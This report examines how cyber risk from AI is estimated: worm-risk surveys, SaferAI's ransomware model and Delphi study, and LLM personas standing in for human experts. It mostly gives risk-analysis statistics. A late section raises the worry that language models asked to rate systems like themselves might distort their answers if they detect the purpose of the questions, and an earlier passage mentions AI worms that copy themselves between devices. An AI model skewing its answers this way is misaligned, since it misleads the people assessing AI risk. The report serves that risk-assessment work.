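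The average damage under the same distribution is about $39 billion per worm. Multiplying this by 38% and 26% gives expected losses of $15 billion and $10 billion a year, the same as the direct medians that Halstead and Righetti consider implausible. They summarise their simulations by the median result, which can be far below the average when losses are so uneven, so their model may look more moderate than it is. In the AI scenario, they find that the expected loss from the first worm rises by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

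The model may also understate the effect of AI, because it doesn't include the number of attackers in each class. Suppose ten hackers in a class would release a worm if they could, and AI enables a random quarter of the class to do so. The chance that at least one of the ten is able to is 94%, but a formula that assumes everyone in a class is equally capable would give 25%. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that it might have been better to include the number of attackers separately.

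### Where respondents disagreed

The largest disagreements were about willingness. These are the median probabilities that at least one attacker in each class would release a data-damaging worm within a year if able to:

| Class of attacker | Halstead and Righetti | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist hackers | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Individual professional hackers | 85% | 85% | 99% |
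| Teams of about ten, such as criminal gangs | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| States such as North Korea and Iran | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| The most capable states, such as the US, China and Russia | 3% | 35% | 5% |

Individual answers also varied widely around the medians. Among both experts and superforecasters, they ranged from close to 0% to more than 60% for every class.

For the most capable states, the historical record supports the lower figures. Halstead and Righetti think these states were probably able to release such worms throughout 1998–2023. NotPetya is the only case in those 26 years, a rate of about 4% a year. At the experts' 35%, such attacks would have occurred in about nine of those years. NotPetya also damaged Russia, which has not released another worm since.

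Some of the disagreement about criminal gangs may come from the definition of a data-damaging worm, which requires it to affect a large number of systems but sets no minimum loss. Someone thinking of a fairly small worm could reasonably give gangs a 90% probability, but the model would then assign that worm at least $1 billion in damage.

In the baseline calculation, most of the risk estimated by the experts comes from the most capable states, while most of the risk estimated by the superforecasters comes from gangs and states such as North Korea. This difference matters for policy because respondents thought that safeguards on AI models would mainly hinder less skilled attackers. They disagreed about how much safeguards would help overall, and about the value of giving defenders a four-month head start with new models.

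### Did the draft influence the answers?

The draft left out Halstead and Righetti's own probabilities and reasoning to avoid anchoring respondents. This seems to have worked for estimates of willingness, since the superforecasters' median for criminal gangs was more than 20 times the authors' own. But the draft could have influenced respondents in other ways. Respondents agreed with the authors' central hypothesis that elite exploits are the main obstacle to creating such worms, but they had read background material written by the authors.

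Where their evidence on capability was ambiguous, Halstead and Righetti moved their own estimates towards those of the survey respondents. They found that they and both groups broadly agree about capability, but this is partly because of that adjustment.

Giving the draft to a random half of the respondents would show whether it changed their answers, but with about 20 people, only a very large effect would be detectable. Halstead and Righetti now think that future surveys should share the full report, including their estimates, so that disagreements are easier to understand. That would make the survey a weaker check on the authors' own estimates, unless respondents also gave theirs before reading the report.

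### Forecasts overtaken by AI progress

Respondents also forecast when AI would reach the capability described in the AI scenario. The median superforecaster said 2029 and the median expert said 2031. In April 2026, about three months after the survey ended, the AI company Anthropic previewed its model Claude Mythos. An earlier Anthropic model had produced working exploits for a set of flaws in the Firefox browser twice in several hundred attempts, whereas Mythos produced them 181 times. Halstead and Righetti wrote that both forecasts "now appear conservative".

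That doesn't prove the forecasts wrong. Halstead and Righetti didn't think AI had met the scenario's conditions, because Anthropic hadn't publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards. But they found it hard to rule out that a freely downloadable model of the same quality would meet them.

The progress made the baseline scenario out of date, because the scenario assumed no further improvement in AI. An analyst can update the estimate by weighting the two scenarios by their probability. If the analyst sees a 30% chance that attackers have the specified capability, the experts' answers give 0.3 × 41% + 0.7 × 12%, or about 21%. The superforecasters' answers give 8%. Both results still depend on opinions from before Mythos existed.

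AI could also produce worms that the study does not cover, since Halstead and Righetti considered only those that cannot rewrite themselves after release. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a more flexible kind, and Scientific American reported that the prototype existed only in an isolated virtual environment. In October, BNN Bloomberg reported that, according to Anthropic, small AI models may be only months away from copying themselves between devices without human help (*Anthropic warns of AI 'worms' spreading across smart gadgets*, 2026). Anyone repeating the survey would need to decide whether to include such worms.

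### The outcome so far

As of early December, no worm appears to have caused $10 billion in damage in 2026, although The Hacker News' *Retadup Worm Resurfaces 7 Years After Takedown to Spread CoffeeLoader Malware* (2026) shows that old worms can return. CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026) put the cost of recent technology outages to the US at more than $6 billion, but that figure combines several outages and is still below $10 billion.

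A borderline case could take years to settle. Crosignani and colleagues published their study six years after NotPetya, and estimates of the attack's cost still range from $2.6 billion to $17 billion. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that there was no clear way to resolve their questions.

If 2026 ends without such a worm, that will be only weak evidence that the superforecasters' estimates were better than the experts'. The experts' baseline estimate implies an 88% chance of this outcome and the superforecasters' implies 95%, so someone who had trusted both groups equally would then favour the superforecasters by 52% to 48%. Under the AI scenario, the probabilities are 59% and 85%, and the same outcome would favour the superforecasters by 59% to 41%. This second comparison applies only if attackers had the specified capability throughout the year.

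## A ransomware model built from all three sources

Ransomware is far more common than destructive worms, but records of it contain little about how many attackers there are or how often they fail. In December 2025 SaferAI, an organisation that researches AI risk management, published a model that fills these gaps with all three kinds of evidence, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took counts of criminal groups and victims from news, leak sites and court records, and shares and costs from security firms' reports. They then asked experts to check the results and estimate how much AI would change them.

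The paper models nine kinds of attack, and an appendix sets out one of the models in full, for ransomware against smaller firms. The attackers are criminal groups of about ten people with resources of around $1 million. Their victims have 75 to 250 employees and yearly revenue of $10 million to $50 million. The attackers get in through a flaw in internet-facing software. They then use double extortion, encrypting the victim's data and threatening to publish a stolen copy.

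The model's baseline is the yearly damage worldwide if attackers get no real help from AI:

damage = groups × attempts per group × chance of success × cost of a success

With the chosen values, this is 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

### From 700 affiliates to ten groups

Nobody keeps a register of ransomware affiliates, so Murray and colleagues start from LockBit, which had 193 at its height. They assume that the three leading ransomware groups have 150 affiliates each and that five others have 50 each, which makes 700. In the appendix, they also estimate that about 80 groups are active, so their total includes no affiliates for about 72 of them. If each of those had just five, the total would be 1,060.

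They then narrow the 700 with a series of assumed shares:

| Share of affiliates that | Low | Chosen | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| are groups of about ten people | 10% | about a third | 50% |
| attack firms of this size | 25% | 40% | 50% |
| use double extortion | 20% | 40% | 70% |
| get in through a software flaw | 32% | 29% | 32% |
| Groups left | 1 | 10 | 40 |

In the chosen column, the count falls from 700 to 200, 80, 32 and finally 9.3, which they round up to ten. (A third of 700 is 233, so they also rounded down at the first step.) They treat 1 and 40 as the 5th and 95th percentiles, but the true percentiles are probably closer together, because the low end combines several low shares and the high end several high ones. If each of the first three shares had a one-in-five chance of being as low as the value in the table, and the three were independent, the chance of all three being that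 low would be under 1%.

The shares for firm size and software flaws come from data on attacks, not attackers. For example, a report by the risk-modelling firm Kovrr put 39% of attacked companies in the $10 million to $50 million revenue band. A real group probably attacks firms of several sizes and by several routes, so the ten groups specialising in this one kind of attack may not exist. This doesn't affect the estimate of total damage, because 200 groups that each devote about 5% of their attempts to this kind of attack do as much damage as ten that do nothing else. But we can't infer that arresting one group would remove a tenth of the damage.

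### Double extortion: 30% or 96%?

The appendix's sources give widely different figures for how common double extortion is. Three security firms found data theft in most of the ransomware cases they examined: Arctic Wolf in 96%, BlackFog in 93% and Group-IB in 83%. But the website Firewall Times reported a second method of extortion in 40.9% of attacks, and Sophos found that only 30% of attacks that encrypted data also involved theft.

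These figures measure different things. The 96% can include thefts without encryption, which are not double extortion. Sophos' 30% counts only attacks with encryption, and it depends on whether the victims knew that someone had copied their data. Double extortion may also have become more common, since the two low figures date from 2023 and the three high ones from 2024 or later. Murray and colleagues chose 40% because the Firewall Times figure was the most directly usable.

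If the share using double extortion were 90% instead, 72 of the 80 groups would use it, and about 21 of those would get in through a software flaw. The yearly damage would rise from $102 million to about $215 million with no other change. Even the high case assumes only 70%, which is lower than the figure in three of the five sources. With 96%, the high case's 40 groups would become 54.

### Three estimates of attempts

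An attempt begins when a group tries to exploit a flaw in a particular firm's system. Scanning the internet for vulnerable systems doesn't count. This definition matters a lot because one source in the appendix reports 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022. That would be about 450 a day for each of the roughly 3,000 people the model assumes work as affiliates.

Murray and colleagues found no count of attempts that used their definition, so they estimated the number in three ways. The first uses a group's capacity. They assume that half of all attempts fail after one day's work, a quarter fail after five days, and a quarter take ten days. The average is 4.25 days, which they round up to five. If six of the group's ten members work on attacks, the group can make six attempts a week. They halve this to three a week, or about 150 a year, because people have to wait for one another.

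The second estimate is based on past attacks. Murray and colleagues conclude that each person carries out three or four successful attacks a year. If 10% of attempts succeed, each person makes about 35 attempts a year, and a group of ten makes about 350.

For the third, they assume a group needs about one ransom payment a month to stay motivated. If 10% of attempts succeed and 30% of those victims pay, 12 payments a year require 400 attempts.

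They settled on 200, giving most weight to capacity, with a range of 75 to 500. The second and third estimates depend on the assumed 10% success rate, but the model later calculates a rate of 6.4%. Using that rate throughout changes both of them:

| Basis of estimate | With 10% success | With 6.4% success |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 150 | 150 |
| Past attacks | 350 | 547 |
| Motivation | 400 | 625 |

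A second problem skews the estimate from past attacks in the opposite direction. Three of its four data points are rates per affiliate. LockBit had about 2,500 victims in four years and 190 affiliates, or roughly three victims per affiliate per year. RansomHub, another large group, had about six if it had as many affiliates as LockBit, and the much smaller LockBit of early 2025 had four or five. Only the fourth is a rate per person, based on two convicted LockBit affiliates who each carried out at least 12 attacks, one over three years and the other over two.

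The appendix defines an affiliate in this model as a whole group but multiplies the rates per affiliate by ten, as if they were rates per person. Under its assumptions, 700 affiliates contain about 3,000 people, or 4.3 each. The rate of 3.5 successes per affiliate is then 0.8 per person, or about eight per group of ten. At a 6.4% success rate, eight successes take about 128 attempts, which is close to the estimate from capacity.

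The figure of 350 could still be right if most affiliates are individuals, as the two convicted men seem to have been. But then there would be fewer than 200 groups of ten, and the first part of the calculation would be too high. The record of successes is also incomplete, because leak sites leave out many victims who pay.

The estimate from past attacks divides known successes by a success rate to get attempts, and the model then multiplies attempts by a success rate to get successes again. If the two rates are the same, they cancel out and don't affect the damage estimate. An analyst could then skip both steps and multiply ten groups by the yearly successes per group and the cost of each success. The damage is about $65 million with eight successes per group and $280 million with 35. The published model implies about 13 successes per group.

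### Success, cost and a check on the total

Murray and colleagues estimate the chance of success by splitting an attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. An attack succeeds only if every stage does. They treat two preparatory stages as certain and give each of the other nine a 50% to 90% chance of success. Multiplying these probabilities gives the 6.4%.

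Security firms' reports helped with some of the nine stages, but the appendix reports finding no statistics on how often attempts to exploit a flaw succeed. The estimated chance of getting in, 60% with a range of 25% to 90%, is therefore largely a judgement. The overall chance of success would be 0.1% if all nine stages were at the bottom of their ranges and 43% if all were at the top.

The model also assigns zero cost to a failed attempt. This understates the damage, because an attacker who steals data but fails to encrypt any can still cost the victim a lot of money.

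Each successful attack costs the victim about $815,000 on average, rounded to $0.8 million in the calculation. Recovery accounts for $650,000 of this, based on Sophos' survey. Sophos asked about each victim's most significant attack, so the figure may be too high for an ordinary one. The other $165,000 covers ransoms, assuming that 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000. In Sophos' survey, 56% of victims paid. Using that share would raise the ransom part to $308,000.

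Murray and colleagues derived the $550,000 from a Sophos figure of $106,000, which they took to be a median. They multiplied it by about five, the ratio of the mean to the median ransom demand in an earlier edition. No source in the appendix gives the $550,000 directly for firms of this size.

The modelers checked their ransom figures against a worldwide total. In the model, ten groups of ten people collect about $21 million a year. If all 3,000 affiliate members earned at the same rate, they would collect roughly $600 million. Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency payments, put ransom payments in 2024 at $813 million. Matching that total would take about 260 attempts per group per year, which gives some support to the model's figure of 200.

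However, this check cannot detect an error in the number of groups. With 21 groups instead of ten, the ransom per person and the worldwide total for 3,000 people would be the same. The check also leaves out recovery costs, which make up four-fifths of the damage.

The model implies about 128 successful attacks a year worldwide. Even if that total is correct, estimating the likelihood of an attack on a particular firm requires the number of firms of this size, which the model doesn't include. If there were a million, each would have about a 0.013% chance per year of suffering this kind of attack. A firm's chance of suffering any ransomware attack would be higher, because the model excludes other attackers and other ways in.

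### One reviewer for each baseline

A cybersecurity expert reviewed each of the nine baseline models in full, and Murray and colleagues usually accepted the expert's suggested changes. They acknowledge that seeing a finished model may anchor the reviewer's judgement. Several experts could reduce this risk by building separate models and then reconciling them, but this would cost more.

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe a test of one reviewer. Before sending him 12 probabilities to assess, they replaced three with false values and wrote false reasons to match. He objected to all three. This shows that he wasn't simply approving what he saw, but the test covered only one person and only probabilities, not the numbers of groups and attempts. The confusion between affiliates and individuals was still in the ransomware model when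 SaferAI published it.

### An earlier test with one benchmark

To estimate AI uplift, the researchers needed to connect an AI model's test scores with what criminals could do with its help. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) had already tried this for a single factor, the chance that a criminal group attacking a large American company succeeds in creating and installing malicious software. Professional forecasters had put that chance at 25% without AI.

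The test scores came from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. For each puzzle, Cybench records how long the fastest human team took, as a measure of difficulty. Experts looked at five puzzles, with times from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, they estimated the group's chance of success if that puzzle was the hardest its AI model could solve. The experts worked in two panels, discussed their first estimates and then revised them.

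Based on the answers, the researchers put the chance at 30–35% with the AI models of the time and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. The published individual answers show how far the two groups diverged. These are the averages of their revised estimates for four of the puzzles:

| Fastest human time | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
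| 123 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 244 minutes | 58% | 33% |

Group A thought that many criminal gangs have limited skills and would gain a lot from a capable AI model. Group B thought that the puzzles were too tidy to show whether a model could help with a real operation. Only five experts gave revised estimates for the 244-minute puzzle, three in group A and two in group B. Their estimates averaged 48%, although none was between 33% and 55%. The average would have been 43% with two experts like those in group A and three like those in group B.

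The discussions helped in some cases. For the easiest puzzle, one expert lowered their estimate from 75% to 30%, close to everyone else's. But people also moved towards their own group. For the 244-minute puzzle, one member of group A went from 40% to 55% after the other two said 55% and 60%. A discussion between the two groups might have shown whether either could persuade the other.

The panel was also small and short of time. The researchers invited 20 people, of whom 11 accepted and nine took part. Two left after the first hour, and the researchers excluded two others who had misunderstood the question. The experts had 15 minutes for each puzzle. Some said that seeing the puzzles in order of difficulty had inclined them to raise their estimate each time.

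### The Delphi study

For the ransomware model, SaferAI extended the method from one factor to ten and added a second set of tests, BountyBench, which uses real software flaws that companies had paid rewards for. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The study followed the IDEA protocol, and superforecasters led the discussion between the two rounds.

Each expert had to estimate ten factors at five levels of AI ability, giving a best guess, a range and reasons for each of the 50 combinations. To limit the work, the researchers left out stages of the attack that already had at least an 85% chance of success.

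The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of groups or the size of a ransom, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. This is partly because a probability of 80% can rise by only a quarter, while the number of attackers has no upper limit.

The main disagreements were about what holds criminals back. Some experts expected AI to bring in new groups, while others said the hardest part of becoming an affiliate is gaining criminals' trust, not technical skill. LockBit, for example, asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. Some thought automation would allow many more attempts, but others doubted that groups would want the extra attention from the police. The experts also disagreed about whether AI could help extract larger ransoms, since company policy and ability to pay limit what a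 victim hands over. Many found it hard to judge this from tests of hacking skill.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as people might if they took their colleagues' disagreement seriously. The correlation between distance and width varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts and averaged 0.38. This does not measure calibration, because a confident expert who disagrees with the group could be right.

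A few answers suggest that the task was too demanding. One expert's estimate for a factor with AI was only a third of the baseline without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for a factor at all five levels of AI ability.

The researchers then had to decide which level the best AI of October 2025 had reached. On BountyBench, the best system they knew of had solved five tasks, which they ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47, from easiest to hardest. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so they assumed that the system could solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder, although it had actually solved two of those 14 and three much harder ones.

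They used the human experts' estimates for the hardest task below this cut-off that the experts had assessed. The appendix ranks that task 13th in one place and 16th in another. If 16th is correct, the task was above the cut-off and they should have used the task ranked third, which would lower the estimated effect of 2025's AI.

### Carrying the uncertainty forward

Multiplying single estimates, such as ten groups by 200 attempts, gives one number and leaves out the range around each estimate. To keep the ranges, Murray and colleagues put the factors into a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which quantities depend on others. The AI test scores are at the start of the network, and changing them changes the distributions for the number of groups, the number of attempts, the chance of success at each stage and the costs. Each stage's probability assumes that the earlier stages succeeded,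 so the network can multiply these probabilities together.

They turn each expert's best guess and range into a probability distribution. For probabilities they use beta distributions, which stay between 0 and 1. For quantities they use a related type called PERT, with a minimum a, a most likely value m and a maximum b. Its mean is

mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

The model then uses Monte Carlo sampling, which repeats the calculation many times with random inputs. In each run, a program picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions and calculates the damage. Together, the results form a distribution of possible damage.

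Using one expert per run preserves links between that person's answers. Suppose one expert expects AI to leave both the number of groups and the number of attempts unchanged, and another expects it to triple both. Keeping each expert's answers together gives combined multipliers of one and nine, which average five. Mixing the answers at random would add two combinations with a multiplier of three, lowering the average to four and making the extremes look less likely.

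Sampling also corrects a bias in the simple calculation, which underestimates average damage. The $102 million comes from multiplying most likely values, but several factors could exceed their most likely value by much more than they could fall below it. The most likely number of groups is ten, but the 95th percentile is 40. Applying the PERT formula to every factor, with the published 5th and 95th percentiles as a rough minimum and maximum, gives an average damage of about $160 million.

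The same effect appears in the Delphi results. The average increase in damage from AI lies above the middle half of the simulated results because a few very high values pull it up.

The network still assumes that factors are independent once the AI test scores are known. It also describes uncertainty about the average yearly damage, not how much damage varies from year to year. It therefore can't give the probability that losses will exceed a chosen amount next year, which an insurer would want to know. Murray and colleagues suggest modelling extreme losses separately.

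### Should experts estimate the total directly?

A critic of SaferAI's approach has argued that it would be more accurate to describe an AI model to experts and ask them how much damage it would cause in a year. Experts could then allow for effects that the calculation leaves out. For example, if attacks became more profitable, more criminals would attempt them, but as losses rose, companies would spend more on defence and the easiest targets would run out.

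The critic also thinks agreement on narrow questions can be misleading. Experts who agree about every factor but disagree about the total must disagree about how the factors fit together. In SaferAI's model, the researchers decided how the factors fit together, so the results don't show this disagreement.

SaferAI's researchers reply that experts find narrow questions easier to answer. They add that people asked for a total may each have a different attack in mind, so their answers could differ without real disagreement. A model with separate factors also shows which ones cause the increase, and so where a defence would help most.

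In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues concede much of the critic's case. They accept that experts can use knowledge that a detailed model will miss. They also warn that experts answering narrow questions may each imagine a different method of attack, so their combined answers may not fit together. This is nearly the opposite of the claim in the reply, that people will imagine different attacks when the question is broad. Both could be true, because a broad question doesn't specify the scenario, and even a narrow one may not specify the method.

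Small errors can also compound when there are many factors. If experts overestimated the probability of each of the nine uncertain stages by a tenth, the estimated overall chance of success would be about 2.4 times the true value. The errors would partly cancel out only if some were overestimates and others underestimates.

Respondents to the worm survey gave both kinds of estimate. The probabilities calculated from separate factors were well above the direct ones, and nobody knows which were more accurate.

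SaferAI's researchers say they don't know whether the benefit of narrow questions remains once the answers are combined, and they hope to try both methods. A fair test would use an outcome that someone will publish, such as Chainalysis' total for ransom payments in the following year. Half the panel could forecast the total directly while the other half estimate its factors. Repeating the test over several years or for several kinds of crime could show which method tends to be more accurate.

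Until there is such evidence, the model is better for comparisons than for absolute amounts. Murray and colleagues "do not recommend making use of the exact numbers for decision-making", and suggest using the results to see which risks deserve attention first. Comparing the results with and without AI cancels some errors. If 90% of groups use double extortion rather than the model's 40%, the model underestimates damage by the same factor in both cases, so the estimated percentage increase doesn't change. But the comparison still depends on estimates of AI's effect, and experts disagree about those. In the earlier benchmark study, group A estimated that an AI model able to solve the 244-minute puzzle would multiply the chance of success at the malware stage by 2.3, while group B estimated 1.3.

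## Language models in place of human experts

SaferAI's nine experts each gave 50 estimates, which covered only one of its nine attack models. Covering all nine required thousands of estimates, so Murray and colleagues used simulated experts to estimate AI uplift for the other eight. These were copies of a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, instructed to answer as cybersecurity specialists.

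Other fields have the same shortage of experts. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, cite an American study of five nuclear plants that needed several hundred experts and several years to estimate hundreds of quantities. They say a typical three-round Delphi study takes three to four months. In cybersecurity, some of the answers could be out of date by then, as soon happened with the worm survey's forecasts of AI progress.

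### How a simulated panel works

SaferAI used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with five personas, each a written description of an expert's background. Lorenz and Fritz adapted these for their own panel, which had a network defender, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer.

Each of SaferAI's simulated experts received its persona, the value of a factor without AI (such as a 60% chance of getting into a system), and the hardest hacking task that the attackers' AI could solve. SaferAI then had it break the task into parts, judge their difficulty, give a first estimate, work out what that estimate's range would imply, and give a final estimate. A second round made little difference in trials, so SaferAI used only one round. A human expert checked all the results for implausible values.

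Lorenz and Fritz imitated a Delphi study more closely. In their version a language model also acts as mediator and summarises the first round anonymously. The simulated experts then revise their answers, and the panel's estimate is the average. Repeating SaferAI's ransomware study this way with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 cost $11 and took 11 minutes.

At that price, an analyst can repeat a study whenever new evidence appears. Lorenz and Fritz tried this with a study of melting ice sheets. GPT-5.1's median forecasts of sea-level rise fell by about 20% when they gave it measurements made after the study. They don't claim that 20% was the right amount.

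### Tests with known answers

Nobody knows how often criminals with a given AI model would succeed, so Lorenz and Fritz tested their panels on something they could check, the scores of AI agents on three sets of hacking tasks (Cybench, BountyBench and CyberGym, which covers 1,507 software flaws). They hid one score at a time, gave the panel the remaining scores and a description of each agent, and asked it to estimate the hidden score.

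In the February 2026 version of the paper, the correlation between estimated and true scores was 0.87 to 0.95 for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. In a later revision with five models, it was 0.91 to 0.98. The average error is a better measure of accuracy, because estimates that were all twice the true scores would still correlate perfectly with them. On Cybench, the average error was less than five percentage points for both GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1. When the two models had to state the scores without seeing any other scores, their errors were 19 and 13 points, so their estimates weren't simply memorised results.

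Part of the success required no knowledge of cybersecurity. On BountyBench, the correlation was about 0.82 even when the researchers hid the names of the agents and tasks. Agents solved at most 12.5% of the tasks that involved finding a flaw, but between 17.5% and 90% of those that involved exploiting or fixing one, so the models could infer much of the answer from the numbers alone. Cybench is a better test of cybersecurity knowledge, because the correlation there was close to zero or negative without names and descriptions and above 0.85 with them.

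The panels were worse at judging their own uncertainty. Their ranges contained the true score 39% to 80% of the time.

These tests show that a language model can predict how AI agents will score on hacking tasks. A ransomware model requires an estimate of how much criminals would gain from such an agent, which also depends on victims' defences, the police and the criminals' own plans. Lorenz and Fritz acknowledge this gap and suggest narrowing it with controlled attack exercises or by comparing estimates with later incidents.

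### Comparisons with human experts

For the ransomware model, Murray and colleagues could compare the simulated experts with the human panel. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of criminal groups, were often lower, by up to 70%. These gaps compound when estimates are multiplied, so two factors that are each 70% too low give a product that is 91% too low. In some cases, the two panels' estimates of the increase in total damage differed by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues accept that their results from simulated experts may be too low, which would affect eight of their nine models.

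The simulated experts also varied less among themselves than the humans did, and sometimes estimated less uplift for a harder task than for an easier one. This is inconsistent, because the instructions said the AI could also solve all the easier tasks. Murray and colleagues suggest that the answers may have depended on how relevant each task was to the attack, or that their ranking of the tasks was wrong. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated SaferAI's earlier Cybench study, they kept each simulated expert's previous answers in view, and the estimates rose steadily with difficulty.

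In that earlier study, two groups of human experts had estimated a criminal group's chance of creating and installing malicious software. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from group A's by an average of 5.0 percentage points, while the two human groups differed by 16.6 points. Lorenz and Fritz see this as support for the method, but it also puts GPT-5.1 at least 11.6 points from group B, and nobody knows which group was right. Opus 4.1's estimates were higher still and differed from group A's by an average of 12.8 points.

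Coming close to one human panel's estimates is also an easy test to pass. The experts knew that the chance without AI was 25%. On four of the five puzzles, someone who ignored the AI and answered 25% every time would have been within 4.5 percentage points of group B on average.

Disagreement can be just as hard to interpret. SaferAI's worksheet listed the ransomware model's 30% payment rate and $550,000 average payment, but the question asked for the average over all successful attacks, whether or not the victim paid, which is $165,000. The human experts started from $550,000. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the study, four of the five simulated experts on each language model started from $165,000, but with clearer wording, all of them started within 6% of $550,000. Because $165,000 is 70% below $550,000, the same confusion could explain SaferAI's largest gaps between human and simulated experts,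 although its simulated panel used a different language model.

Clearer wording would not remove the disagreement about the number of attackers and attempts. These are the median estimates for the most capable AI in the ransomware study:

| Factor | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

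Multiplying the two factors gives about 8,400 attempts a year for GPT-5.1 and 157,500 for Opus 4.1, nearly 19 times as many. SaferAI's finding that simulated experts produce low estimates of quantities therefore doesn't apply to language models in general. Both models' outputs listed the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and a shortage of new victims, so the stated reasons would not help an analyst choose between the estimates. GPT-5.1 and both Claude models date from 2025. Newer models may do better, but a comparison with human experts can't show that they do.

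### What scored forecasts show

Forecasting tournaments compare predictions with actual outcomes. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI forecasting bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals' combined forecasts led by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

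In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result from the institute's own benchmark. This result makes it hard to argue that language models can't forecast at all.

The tournaments contain little evidence about cyberattacks, however. Metaculus lists 17 subject categories for its spring 2026 tournament, none of them cybersecurity. Any questions about attacks would be in a broader category such as technology and wouldn't be scored separately. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), based on a workshop of 22 experts, notes that ForecastBench hasn't covered the specialised technical questions that matter most for AI risk either.

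Risk models also require a different kind of forecast from tournaments. A tournament question might be how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, whereas a risk model needs an estimate of how many ransomware groups there would be if AI could solve a particular task. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers it an open question whether AI's forecasting success extends to conditional forecasts like this. Nobody publishes a count of ransomware groups by AI capability, so most of SaferAI's estimates could never be scored.

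A tournament bot also differs from a model that has been given a persona in a prompt. The winner of the spring tournament ran several news searches in parallel and combined forecasts from repeated runs. An analyst who wants to rely on tournament results should use a system that has competed, and test it on cyber questions whose answers will be published, such as next quarter's leak-site counts or next year's insurance claims.

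### How many experts is a simulated panel worth?

Simulated experts are even more likely than human experts to make the same mistakes, because five personas run on one language model all draw on the same training data, including public reports on cybercrime. Lorenz and Fritz tested how much the personas matter by replacing all five with identical superforecaster personas. The panel's estimates changed by an average of only 3.0 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus 4.1.

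They also found that different personas on the same model gave estimates 2.4 points apart, while the same persona on different models gave estimates 4.8 points apart. Variance depends on the square of these gaps, and (2.4 / 4.8)² is one quarter, so as a rough estimate the choice of model accounts for at least three-quarters of the variation. By the same formula as for human experts with correlated errors, five personas on the same model with a correlation of 0.75 are worth only 1.25 independent experts. Even that is a generous estimate, because comparing models with one another can't reveal mistakes they all make.

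Discussion reduces the variety further. After the mediator's summary, the gap between personas on one model shrank from 2.4 points to 0.5. In the ransom question, only one of the Opus 4.1 personas had started from $550,000 as SaferAI intended. After it was told that its estimate of $575,000 was far above the others, it cut the figure to $275,000 because, it wrote, it was an outlier and "should moderate downward". The equivalent GPT-5.1 persona kept its answer and wrote that the others might be using a different definition. About half of the written reasons from the two models cited the panel's average or feedback, compared with 0.6% of the human experts' reasons. The humans had talked in a workshop, so they had less need to cite the panel in writing. Even so, an analyst should keep the first-round answers and check whether the discussion removed a correct minority view.

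A direct test of independence would measure errors instead of disagreements. An analyst could ask five personas on each of five models from different companies about 100 facts published after the models' training data ends, such as claim rates for different insurers and attack counts for different countries. Because the true values are known, the analyst could calculate how strongly errors correlate between personas on one model and between models. As with the seed questions in Cooke's method, the facts should cover several years and kinds of attack.

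Some of the questions should be ones for which a well-known published statistic is misleading. For example, the analyst could ask what share of a cyber insurer's larger customers claimed for ransomware last year. The answer is probably around 1%, far below the rates in Sophos' surveys. If models from every company answered well above the true rate, they would share a bias that adding more models could not remove.

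Jackson and colleagues also worry about shared bias because language models would be estimating the danger of systems built like themselves. A model that detected the purpose of the questions might give distorted answers, and its copies would probably distort theirs in the same way. Including human experts in the panel would help reveal this distortion.

Using several different systems seems to help. In Metaculus's spring tournament, the best bot trailed the professionals by 4.5 points, while teams of two to ten bots trailed by about two points. Larger teams included weaker bots and did worse, and in the summer tournament all 274 bots combined trailed by 12 points. For a simulated panel, an analyst should therefore choose a few strong models from different companies and publish their estimates separately. Averaging GPT-5.1's 27 criminal groups and Opus 4.1's 175 would give 101, which is far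 from both panels' estimates.

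## Methods for combining sources

An analyst with a claims rate, a survey result and an expert panel's estimate usually needs to combine them into a single probability. The formulas for this are short. They work only if all the sources describe the same event and the analyst knows how much their evidence overlaps, and checking these conditions often takes more effort than the calculation.

### Checks before any formula

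Three earlier figures seem relevant to the yearly chance that ransomware hits a British company with at least 250 employees: 7% from the British government's survey, about 1.2% for Coalition's largest customers, and 1.3% from the Dutch estimate. Their average, 3.2%, isn't the probability of any particular event, because the survey includes failed attacks, Coalition counts insurance claims in five countries, and the Dutch data ended in 2022.

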